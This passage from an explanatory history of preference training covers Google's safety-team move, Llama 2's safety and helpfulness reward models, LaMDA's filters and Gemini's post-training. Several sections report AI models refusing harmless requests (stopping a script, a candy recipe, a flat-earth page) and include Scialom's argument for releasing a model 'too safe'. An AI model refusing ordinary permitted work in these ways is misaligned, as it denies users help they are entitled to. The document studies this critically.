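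Outsiders were more concerned about the leadership shuffle. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, who predicted that more talent would leave. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, thought Google needed to catch up in coding but that Hassabis cared more about research that mattered less to its current competitive position. These complaints are about Google's ability to compete and have little bearing on how safely it trains its models.

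Google's next step drew objections about safety. In late August, the company told staff that a team of roughly 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the transfer as part of a wider reorganization in early September.

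Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

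The move seems to affect testing more than training. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* states that the safety teams for model behavior, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind, and that the departing team will keep access to DeepMind's computers. The article is an unsigned summary, so it deserves less weight than the Journal's reporting. If it is right, the people who check Gemini for some of the most serious dangers work for the department that lobbies governments, but those who tune its behavior still work beside its developers.

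It is unclear how many of the 90 came from the Responsible AI teams that Google moved out of Research in 2024. But the 90 complained of losing sight of the Gemini teams' work, and Pichai gave a very similar reason for that earlier move, saying that people working on responsible AI should be near the models.

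## Meta's separate safety and helpfulness reward models in Llama 2

The product group that Meta formed in February 2023 released its first chat model, Llama 2-Chat, that July. The model came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta let nearly any company download it and use it commercially. Meta trained it with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and wrote a rule that picks one of the two scores for each reply. DeepMind had also used two reward models for Sparrow, but combined their scores.

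### Why Meta trained two models

Touvron and colleagues explain their use of two reward models by citing Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict but had trained one reward model on both. Meta's researchers thought the conflict could confuse a single model, which would have to learn both which reply is better and how to tell hostile prompts from safe ones. They do not cite DeepMind's Sparrow paper, so DeepMind's design may not have influenced theirs.

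Two of Meta's examples show how helpfulness and safety can conflict. In one, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up, and the reply lists the steps. The helpfulness model scores this reply 0.98 out of 1, and the safety model scores it 0.21. In the other, a user wants to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the reply is a refusal that recommends honesty. It scores 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Averaging the two scores would put both replies at a little under 0.6, hiding the fact that the first is unsafe and the second unhelpful.

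Meta started each reward model as a copy of the chat model so that both would contain the same knowledge. Without that shared knowledge, a reward model might fail to detect a confidently stated fabrication and score it highly.

### The comparisons and the margin

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 and the last 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the model, and chose one. On the safety task, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe reply and chose the safer of the two, whereas Anthropic's workers had picked the more harmful one. Separating the tasks let Meta give each its own guidelines, since clear instructions for making a bomb are helpful but unsafe.

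Safety annotators also labeled each reply as safe or unsafe. Both replies were safe in 47 percent of the comparisons, and only the preferred one was safe in 18 percent. Meta left out any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed people would also find the safer reply better. This made the data more consistent, but it meant Meta had decided in advance to favor safety in the cases where safety and helpfulness conflict most sharply.

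Annotators marked how much better the chosen reply was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Unlike Anthropic, which had weighted the comparisons it kept equally, Meta put this information into the loss by subtracting a margin *m*:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

Meta tried two sets of margins. The larger set was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near ties. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen reply 1.5 and the other 0.5. For a near tie, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31, as in ordinary training. If the annotator marked the chosen reply as slightly better, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If the annotator marked it as significantly better, the loss is −log σ(−2), or 2.13, and training pushes the two scores much further apart.

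In a test of the helpfulness model, the larger margins raised accuracy on the clearest comparisons from 79.1 to 80.7 percent, but average accuracy only from 62.5 to 62.9 percent. They also pushed scores toward the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues thought might cause problems later, because algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

### What the safety model learned from

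Meta trained the safety model on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which together made up 90 percent of the mix. The other 10 percent were helpfulness comparisons from Meta and public datasets. These were especially useful when both replies were safe and had to be ranked on other grounds. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety comparisons, so the two models differed in the balance of their training data.

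The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between scores, so a low score means only that a reply is worse than others, not that it is unsafe. Meta therefore added another term to the safety model's loss to teach it to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model identified 73.0 percent of unsafe replies without this term and 90.4 percent with it. Average accuracy on the comparisons also rose slightly, from 63.7 to 64.5 percent. The added term probably mattered more than the margin, because Meta's rule for combining the scores depends on a cutoff.

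### How Meta combined the scores

Meta tagged the prompts in its training set that might lead to an unsafe reply. For a prompt *p* and a reply *g*, with R_s as the safety score and R_h as the helpfulness score, the combined score is

R_c(g | p) = R_s(g | p) if *p* is tagged or R_s(g | p) < 0.15, and R_h(g | p) otherwise.

Here is how the rule treats three replies, with invented scores:

| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used |
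|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged as risky | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 (safety) |
| Not tagged | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 (safety, because it is under 0.15) |
| Not tagged | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 (helpfulness) |

Meta then converted the chosen scores from the 0-to-1 scale back to an unbounded one, using log [R/(1 − R)], and rescaled ("whitened") them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The conversion turns the three scores above into 0.85, −2.20 and 2.20. If they were the whole batch, whitening would then make them about 0.31, −1.35 and 1.04, though Meta's real batches had 512 replies. Finally, Meta subtracted the usual KL penalty.

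On Meta's safety test set, the cutoff of 0.15 flagged only 55 percent of the unsafe replies (its recall), but 89 percent of the replies it flagged were unsafe (its precision). Meta evidently preferred missing some unsafe replies to penalizing many safe ones, since a cutoff of 0.5 would have caught far more. Precision was probably lower on ordinary prompts, where unsafe replies are rarer.

Because the recall is so low, the tags matter a lot. The Ponzi scheme reply had a safety score of 0.21, which is above the cutoff. It would earn 0.21 if Meta had tagged the prompt but 0.98 if Meta had missed it, and training would then encourage the model to explain how to set up a fraud. The refusal to help cheat car buyers would earn 0.95 with a tag and 0.20 without one. On tagged prompts, the rule ignores the helpfulness model entirely, so a safe but useless reply can still earn a high reward.

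Meta describes this rule only for PPO, which it added in the last of five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. Through the fourth version, it relied on rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model generated several replies to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned it on the reply a reward model scored highest. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on these replies. The reward models therefore influenced Llama 2-Chat throughout, while the rule with the 0.15 cutoff may have affected only the final stage.

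### How accurate the two models were

Touvron and colleagues tested how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which reply was better:

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, "significantly better" only | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, "significantly better" only | 64.6% | 80.7% |
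| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Many of the comparisons were close to ties, which helps explain why the overall figures are not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give. The choices got closer as the chat model improved and annotators had to pick between two good replies. GPT-4, when asked to choose the better answer, agreed with Meta's annotators only about 58 percent of the time on either test.

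Each reward model did better than the other on its own test, the helpfulness model by 7 points and the safety model by only 1.7. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, which may be why it did nearly as well as the safety model on the safety test.

These results are weak evidence that two reward models are better than one, because Meta did not report results for a single model trained on all the data. Anthropic's single reward model had handled both helpfulness and safety data, especially at larger sizes. Meta may have been right that separate models were easier to train, but its published results are not enough to tell.

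Meta also set a cutoff on the separate safety score and used the score to control context distillation, a technique from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Meta placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collected the model's reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction.

Adding a safety instruction improved bad replies but could spoil good ones. When a user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the model without the instruction explained that the cartoonist Thomas Nast had drawn the elephant in the 19th century. With the instruction, it lectured the user about stereotypes and did not explain the symbol. Meta therefore kept the new reply only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

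### What more safety data did

To find out how safety data affected the chat model, Meta trained six versions on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples and different amounts of safety data, from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose substantially and the most unsafe replies gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score hardly changed. Touvron and colleagues suggested that they already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a drop.

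Meta scored the results with its own reward models, so this experiment has the same weakness as OpenAI's automated metric for Rule-Based Rewards. Average scores can also hide a problem that affects few prompts. While using the models, the researchers noticed that those with more safety training answered some questions more cautiously, and they built a classifier to count false refusals, their term for over-refusal.

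As Meta added safety data, false refusals on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from one to eight, or from 0.006 to 0.05 percent. Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but are not, and on these the rate rose from 15 to 27 percent. One prompt asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a candy. The model responded as if it were an illegal drug and offered the user support with addiction. Most users would seldom get such a refusal, but someone who works with alarming words every day might get many.

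Llama 2's answers to a question about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert, suggest how the safety reward model could encourage misplaced warnings. The chat model trained with 1 percent of the safety data wrongly described a savory stir-fry, and its answer scored 0.47 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The version trained with all the safety data warned the user against sexual activity with a pan, and its answer scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If Meta had tagged such a prompt as risky, training would have used the safety score and favored the warning.

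Meta's human safety evaluation could not have detected excessive refusals. Raters scored replies to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 to 5, and only a 1 or a 2 counted as a violation. A safe but unhelpful reply got a 3, so a model that refused every prompt would have had a violation rate of zero. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models, although Meta warned that its content standards probably favored its own model.

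Meta's red team provided a more demanding test. More than 350 people spent several months attacking the model to find its weaknesses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 as Meta retrained it. Meta also trained on the attacks, so some of the improvement may be specific to the kinds its testers had already tried.

### The complaint that Llama 2 was too safe

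In the Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 713* (2023), Thomas Scialom, who helped lead the Llama 2 project, told the host, Jon Krohn, that since the release people had mainly complained that the model wrote poor code and that it was "too safe". He recalled a user asking about killing a script, a common term for stopping a program, and the model answering that killing is wrong.

Scialom partly blamed the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before each conversation, and said the model was better without it. But Meta's experiments had shown that false refusals increased with the amount of safety data, so the system prompt can't be the whole explanation.

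He also defended the result, arguing that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the output and cut off users, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can alter the model. He thought this called for a higher standard than OpenAI or Anthropic needed. Since no one had released an open model of this kind before, he preferred to start too safe and relax the restrictions in later releases if necessary.

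Scialom's argument is a reasonable one for caution, but it supports the safety training less well than it seems to. The person he was worried about, someone determined to misuse an open model, can retrain it to remove the refusals, while an ordinary user with a harmless request, such as how to stop a program, has to put up with them. His argument better supports testing a model thoroughly before release, because a company can't recall published weights.

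Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter version but did not release it with the others, which Touvron and colleagues attributed to a lack of time for red teaming. Krohn had noticed that this model did worse than the other sizes on a safety chart, and Scialom confirmed on the Super Data Science Podcast that this was one of the main reasons Meta held it back. He didn't know whether the fine-tuning or the evaluation had gone wrong, and the team did not want to delay the other sizes by up to three weeks to find out. A product group in a hurry had therefore let a bad safety result stop the release of one model, though it already had a larger, more capable model and two smaller ones ready.

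### Who brought the method to Meta

The Llama 2 paper is signed "GenAI, Meta", and its contribution appendix sorts the authors by seniority, with two groups of leaders above "core contributors" and "contributors". The appendix does not name any teams, identify who built the reward models, or include a heading for safety, so it is much less useful than OpenAI's credits for GPT-4.

The acknowledgments are a better clue, because they list 21 people who organized the internal red team, and four of them (Dan Bikel, Cristian Canton Ferrer, Pushkar Mishra and Rashi Rungta) also co-wrote the paper. The red team included people with expertise in responsible AI, and Meta used the team's findings to train both the chat model and the reward models. People doing safety work therefore helped shape Llama 2-Chat. However, the appendix lists these four as "contributors" rather than among the project's leaders,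 and organizing a red team doesn't prove that someone belonged to a safety team.

Scialom told Latent Space that Meta's first project to collect annotations for RLHF was Galactica Instruct, a later version of its science language model Galactica that could follow instructions. He and his colleagues had released Galactica in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. They had not trained it with human feedback, and it drew fierce criticism for inventing papers. They planned to build Galactica Instruct into Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, but never released it because of the backlash.

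Eight of Galactica's nine authors later co-wrote the Llama 2 paper, and three of them (Scialom, Guillem Cucurull and Robert Stojnic) are in its leadership groups. Their background was not in AI safety. Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that he and Stojnic were "product people who ended up doing hardcore research". They had founded Papers with Code, a website that links research papers to their code, which Meta bought in 2019. Taylor described the Galactica team as seven or eight people inside Meta's research organization when language models were not a company priority.

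Scialom recalled that after ChatGPT came out, Meta's leadership suddenly wanted its own version as soon as possible. He had millions of dollars to spend on annotation and was responsible for producing an instruction-following model that could compete with GPT-3.5. At first he planned to spend most of the money on example replies, and to collect some preference data because "everyone is doing it".

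After a few weeks, his team found that the model's replies were mostly better than the ones annotators had written. Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540 and focused on comparisons. According to the paper, many of the researchers had preferred supervised training at the outset, when reinforcement learning seemed to them "a somewhat shadowy field". Lambert's impression that RLHF had surprised skeptical language researchers was therefore correct.

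Scialom said Meta adopted RLHF because it wanted a chat model as good as OpenAI's, the companies with good chat models used human preferences, and the method turned out to work. He said Meta did the safety training because releasing the weights made the company more responsible for what the model could do. The safety label may therefore have had little to do with why Meta took up preference training, but a lot to do with why it trained a second reward model.

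Published papers seem to have carried most of the method. Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that his team took a lot of inspiration from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety work and applied every method it could, along with some new ones. The Llama 2 paper bears this out in detail:

| Part of Llama 2's training | Source that Meta cites |
|---|---|
| Basic reward model loss | OpenAI's InstructGPT paper |
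| Reinforcement learning setup | OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing text |
| Finding that the two goals conflict | Anthropic's paper on helpful and harmless assistants |
| Choosing the best of several replies | Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper |
| Context distillation | Anthropic's 2021 paper on a general assistant |
| Borderline prompts for testing refusals | OpenAI's GPT-4 report |

Scialom told Latent Space that nobody had published the details behind ChatGPT or Claude, such as how many annotations to buy or how often to retrain, so Meta had to "reinvent the wheel". This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had published its data counts and weekly retraining schedule the year before. But Anthropic had collected well under 200,000 comparisons, so Meta couldn't learn from the paper whether collecting a million would be worth the money.

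Scialom had written his doctoral thesis on generating text with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's original RLHF research had inspired some of that work. As a student he couldn't afford to pay annotators, so he had used a model's judgments in place of theirs.

The team that adopted the method was therefore a product group, and its leaders included several researchers who had started working with human feedback before the group existed. Safety staff most likely helped with testing and data rather than introducing the method, though the contribution appendix is too vague to rule out a larger role. Scialom's account is first-hand, but he was describing his own project while still employed by Meta. His account does fit the author list, the affiliation and the citations.

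### What Llama 3 kept and dropped

Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. The company still collected human preferences over several rounds, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to pick the best of several replies for fine-tuning. But it replaced PPO with direct preference optimization because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

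Direct preference optimization does not use a reward score, so the rule with the 0.15 cutoff no longer applied. Meta also went back to one reward model covering different capabilities. It filtered out comparisons between similar replies, whereas for Llama 2 it had kept them and given them a margin of zero.

Human-written examples largely disappeared as well. Scialom told Latent Space that Meta started Llama 3's post-training with replies written by Llama 2, because people's answers would have been worse, and that the process used almost no human-written answers. Human annotations made up 2.4 percent of the multilingual fine-tuning data, according to the paper. People still corrected the model. When both replies to a coding prompt were bad, for example, Meta could ask the annotator to fix the better one, which produced both a comparison and a good example.

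Llama 2's training had concentrated on helpfulness and following instructions in English. For Llama 3, Meta widened the training to cover code, reasoning and other languages, and changed its safety work because users had complained about false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta set targets for false refusals as well as for violations, and trained on borderline prompts, which it had used only as a test for Llama 2. Meta also offered developers Llama Guard, a separate classifier that checks prompts and replies for unsafe content, which they could adjust without retraining the chat model.

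## Google's preference training, from LaMDA to Gemini

Google had two chatbots of its own to learn preference training from, while Meta learned it largely from other companies' papers. Google researchers trained LaMDA on human ratings without reinforcement learning, and DeepMind added reinforcement learning for Sparrow. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it was using RLHF on its main commercial model. Researchers from both earlier projects worked on Gemini, but Google cited Anthropic for the method.

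### LaMDA's ratings and filters

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. The researchers had crowdworkers rate each reply by itself instead of collecting preference data. The crowdworkers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether the reply violated a written safety objective.

The researchers based the objectives on Google's AI Principles and sorted them into three groups: risks of harm, unjust treatment, and misinformation. The objectives ruled out health claims, financial advice, content promoting alcohol or fireworks, and anything a reader could take as support for a political party.

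To collect replies for rating, Google asked employees, volunteers and crowdworkers to hold about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others people tried to get LaMDA to violate a safety objective. Three crowdworkers then rated each of the 48,000 or so replies. A reply counted as safe only if at least two answered "no" for every objective, and about 86 percent of the replies passed.

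Google then trained LaMDA to predict the ratings, using examples that each contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "unsafe", and a rating of 0 or 1. The same model could therefore write replies and rate them. Rating a reply took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply and needed to process only a few more tokens.

In use, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies and discarded any with a predicted safety score below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

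3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has 0.85, 0.8 and 0.6. The first scores 3.35 and the second 3.95, so the user sees the second, although it is slightly less likely to make sense. Safety is a separate threshold, so a reply that fails it is excluded however high it scores. Sparrow's reward, by contrast, let a good answer offset a broken rule.

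Google also used classifiers trained on the ratings to select 800,000 acceptable turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue in the pretraining data, and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. This trained LaMDA to imitate approved text, but it was never rewarded for replies it generated.

The main safety result came from testing LaMDA on 1,458 turns held back from the hostile conversations. Making the model larger did little for safety by itself, as Thoppilan and colleagues had expected, since pretraining teaches a model to reproduce its source text, safe and unsafe alike. Fine-tuning on the ratings improved safety significantly, but LaMDA remained far behind crowdworkers Google had asked to write safe replies. Those crowdworkers had little training, so they were not an especially high standard.

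This was a good argument for paying people to judge replies, but it did not show whether reinforcement learning would help. Filtering also had an advantage over reinforcement learning, because a developer can set a stricter threshold for one application than for another without retraining the model. The biggest weakness, which Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged, was that they had combined all the objectives into one safety score, so nobody could give slurs more weight than tax advice.

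### What Bard used in 2023

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, running on LaMDA. It later switched Bard to PaLM 2, a newer language model, and then to Gemini in December. Google had not used reinforcement learning to train LaMDA as of January 2022 but had used it to train Gemini by December 2023. Its papers on the two models do not show when Bard first ran on a model trained this way.

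The best clue is a set of comparisons that Google published with Gemini. They include a September 2023 version of Bard that ran on PaLM 2 and that Google described as having "an older post-training recipe". Google had therefore changed how it trained the chatbot between that version and the Gemini one. The description fits a recipe that included RLHF, but it also fits supervised fine-tuning and ranking, as with LaMDA.

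Google probably used RLHF in Bard before Gemini, though this is an inference, without direct evidence. Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, OpenAI had published its method in 2022, and the Sparrow researchers joined the same unit as Google Brain in April 2023.

### How Google trained Gemini

Google published its first account of Gemini's training in December 2023 and later revised it substantially. The revision can't be earlier than February 2024, because it uses the name Gemini for the app that had been called Bard until then. The two versions differ on several points that matter here:

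| Subject | First version | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | "Instruction tuning", made up of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | "Post-training", beginning with the collection of prompts |
| Reward model | One model with separate scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety | Safety preferences join the overall training mixture; Gemini Ultra's model card mentions "multi-objective reward models" |
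| Medical advice | Listed as a harm | Listed as a harm if "ungrounded" |
| Source of harmful prompts | Policy experts, engineers and language models | Also automated red teaming |

Gemini's post-training stages were fairly conventional by then. Google started with prompts meant to represent real use, then did supervised fine-tuning, trained a reward model, and applied reinforcement learning. It produced separate versions of Gemini for its own chat app and for outside developers.

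Google tried different mixtures of training data on small models first and found that the results carried over well to larger ones. It also concluded that data quality mattered more than quantity, especially for larger models.

Google isolated the effect of RLHF by training one version of Gemini Pro with supervised fine-tuning alone and another with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, then having people compare their answers to questions about images. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where 0 means no preference, people preferred the RLHF version by 0.22. In a separate comparison on coding, they preferred Gemini Pro to the September 2023 version of Bard by 0.19. The tasks were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gain from RLHF was about as large as the gain from a new model and a new recipe together, which would have been enough to persuade a product team to use RLHF.

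Google also used fine-tuning and RLHF to make Gemini more accurate. In the revised results, the share of inaccurate replies to factual questions fell from 6.7 to 3.8 percent. In Google's test of unanswerable questions, the share that Gemini Pro flagged as unanswerable rose from zero to 69 percent with this training. Google did not report the separate effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

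### Safety preferences in the mixture

For safety, Google listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech and suggestions of dangerous behavior, then gathered prompts likely to produce each type. Policy experts and engineers wrote some prompts after seeing the model fail, and language models generated others from a written policy and a few keywords.

Google used these prompts in both stages of training. For supervised fine-tuning, it collected safe and helpful replies from people and from a language model that revised its own answers to follow Google's written policies. For reinforcement learning, it selected prompts and replies that reflected known failures and its list of harms. It then asked people which replies were better. These comparisons were "included into the overall RL reward model training mixture".

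Google mixed the data, whereas Meta's design for Llama 2 had one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. The first version of Google's account makes this difference look smaller. It describes a "multi-headed" reward model, a single network with several final layers that each produce their own score, so Google could still tell a safety score from a helpfulness score. Google then combined the scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety in a weighted sum.

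A weighted sum is simple, but the weights are hard to choose. The following example uses invented scores and leaves out factuality:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prompt: unsafe answer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Risky prompt: refusal | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Harmless prompt: useful answer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
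| Harmless prompt: overcautious answer | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.675 | 0.785 |

With equal weights, the right reply scores highest in both cases, but the refusal scores only slightly higher than the unsafe answer. Putting 70 percent of the weight on safety widens that gap, but the overcautious answer then scores higher than the useful one, so training would push the model toward over-refusal.

Meta's rule avoids this conflict by using only the safety score on prompts that Meta had tagged as risky and, in most other cases, only the helpfulness score. In both examples, it would score the correct answer much higher than the other. But it can strongly reward an unsafe answer to a risky prompt that Meta failed to tag. Google's approach does not depend on tagging every dangerous prompt in advance.

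Google did not publish the weights it used or explain whether they varied by prompt. Its one-sentence description also leaves unclear whether Google added the scores while training the reward model or afterward.

A shared reward model had other practical advantages. Google had to run only one network to score each reply, and what that network learned about language from the helpfulness comparisons could help it score safety. When someone found a new way to elicit harmful replies, Google could add comparisons covering it to the mixture without building anything new.

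The drawback of a single reward model is that every group has to share it. If the safety comparisons contain too many good refusals, the model may learn to favor refusals in general, as happened at OpenAI. Google called it "critical" to balance examples in which the model should decline with examples in which it should help. A safety group must also agree with its colleagues on how much of the mixture it gets, whereas with two reward models it could retrain its own and leave the other alone.

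### Did the safety training work?

Google gave little evidence that training on safety preferences reduced Gemini's policy violations. It reported that the violation rate fell over time, but gave no figures for the text models and did not test a version trained without those preferences. Its red team found that early versions complied with requests promoting violence or self-harm after simple jailbreaks. Google said it had addressed this in later models.

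The training also did not generalize fully. Examples of safe replies to text did not make the model safe when a harmful request combined text and an image, so Google had to create separate examples for those requests. Hate speech in Japanese can target different groups from hate speech in American English, so Google asked local experts which topics to cover.

Google illustrated the improvement with a request for a website that presents the Earth as flat. An older version of Bard, running on PaLM 2, wrote the page. Gemini called the idea "ethically questionable" and told the user to consult NASA. Google labeled this reply "safer and more helpful". It is safer under a policy against misinformation, but it does not seem more helpful to someone who wanted the page. Gemini added advice for anyone writing satire, but it could have asked whether the user wanted satire, or written a page that was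 obviously a joke.

Medical advice was a problem for all three chatbots. LaMDA's objectives prohibited it, and training had failed to stop Sparrow from giving it. In Gemini's tests, Google singled out two areas as needing improvement, medical advice and harassment. Google had meanwhile made its list of harms less strict, and the later version counts medical advice as a harm only if it is "ungrounded." The change is sensible, because a chatbot that won't discuss medicine at all is of little use to someone who is ill. But it makes the raters' job harder, since they can usually recognize medical advice but may need a doctor to judge whether it is well grounded.

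### Anthropic in the citations, DeepMind in the credits

Google cited a paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for RLHF. The first version of Google's account also cited that paper for the need to balance helpfulness against harm. Google cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper for fine-tuning on example replies, and Meta's Llama 2 paper for the finding that data quality matters more than quantity. Meta had learned much of its method from Anthropic and OpenAI, so by the end of 2023 the companies were citing one another.

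Google followed Glaese and colleagues' Sparrow paper in testing whether Gemini's answers reinforced stereotypes, and used its bias score. But Google's descriptions of instruction tuning and safety training don't cite Sparrow or mention its most distinctive feature, a classifier that checks a reply against one rule at a time. Google did cite GopherCite, Sparrow's predecessor, when it described training Gemini to support its answers with sources.

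The credits make it unlikely that Google learned RLHF from Anthropic and ignored DeepMind's work, although the citations alone might suggest it. In the revised version, the lead for human data is Amelia Glaese, who had been one of Sparrow's two technical leads. Google defines a lead as someone responsible for that part of the work throughout the project.

At least 22 of Sparrow's 34 authors are in Gemini's credits. A 23rd may be as well, but several Google employees share that name. The total is less impressive than it looks because Google credited a very large number of people, including executives such as Demis Hassabis, and a "contributor" may have been only partly involved. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised Sparrow, is listed as a contributor. Maja Trębacz, one of Sparrow's first authors, is listed as a "core contributor", Google's label for people with a significant impact.

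The LaMDA researchers who went on to work on Gemini mostly worked on the app. Heng-Tze Cheng and Ed Chi co-led research for the Gemini app, YaGuang Li co-led its fine-tuning, and Quoc Le was one of its overall technical leads. Sissie Hsiao and Amar Subramanya, the Google Assistant executives who took over Bard, knew about LaMDA by January 2022, when Thoppilan and colleagues thanked them for their help. Google also seems to have kept LaMDA's practice of filtering and ranking replies, since it described both steps as part of the system around the Gemini app's model.

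A third group, the reinforcement learning specialists, had worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go. It included David Silver, who co-led fine-tuning, and Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser, who co-led reinforcement learning techniques. Google therefore had people who knew how to collect human judgments and others who knew how to optimize against a reward, and did not need to hire either from a rival. Anthropic's papers may still have affected particular choices. But the Sparrow citation is most likely missing because Google's researchers cited the best-known paper on RLHF for a method that some of their colleagues had already used.

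### Who put preference training into Gemini

Google credited safety staff as part of the team that built Gemini. Slav Petrov led post-training overall. Jilin Chen led safety and is listed with the leads for instruction tuning, human data and reinforcement learning. The Gemini app had its own safety leads, including Harish Ganapathy, whom the LaMDA researchers had thanked. Google described the project as a joint effort of Google DeepMind, Google Research, the Bard and Assistant teams, and several other divisions.

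Other groups set standards and checked the results:

- **Policy experts** helped write the harmful prompts. Google's safety policies defined the categories of harm and the standard for launch.
- **An assurance group outside the development team** tested the model on data that the developers never saw. It passed back only general findings, so that nobody could train the model to pass the test.
- **Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council** reviewed the project and set targets in areas such as child safety, according to the first version of Google's account.
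- **Google's AI Principles team** assessed products such as the paid version of the chat app before launch.

These groups could influence what Gemini was trained to do and, at least in principle, whether Google released it, but they did not train it. The receiving team was the model-development organization, which included a safety group and worked closely with the people building the app. This arrangement resembles OpenAI's for GPT-4 more than Meta's for Llama 2, where a product group did the training and the credits identify no safety lead.

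The credits don't show whether Chen's group counts as a safety team, if that means a team with no product to ship. Its members had a safety task, but they were working on a commercial model with a launch date. They had little need to persuade anyone to adopt RLHF, because the colleagues responsible for factual accuracy and image understanding were already using it. The safety group could add its comparisons to a reward model that Google would have trained anyway.

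## AI feedback, from Anthropic's Constitutional AI to Google

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. In September 2023, a group at Google took up the idea for a different reason, the expense of human annotators. Later that year, *Gemini* (2023), a technical report from another group at Google, described part of its model's training as "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". In that part, a language model produced some of the safe replies that Gemini learned to imitate, but people judged the safety comparisons that went into Gemini's reward model.

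### Why Anthropic wanted a model to judge harm

Anthropic's earlier assistants refused too much. When a user asked one trained on human judgments why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". *Constitutional AI* traces these refusals to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to hostile prompts. The researchers still wanted an assistant that explains its objections when it declines, which their earlier work had failed to produce.

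Anthropic's researchers also had a longer-term reason for using AI feedback. If AI systems come to match or exceed people at more tasks, people will need help from other AI systems to supervise them. A list of principles that anyone can read is also easier to understand than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can summarize. And a developer that changes its mind about what counts as harmful can edit the list instead of paying for new labels.

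Anthropic filed the paper under "Alignment" on its website. In an undated memo, it called the method "a new approach to AI safety" and listed scalability among its other benefits. So Anthropic labeled the method as safety work from the start, but also promoted its convenience.

### Stage one: the model corrects its own replies

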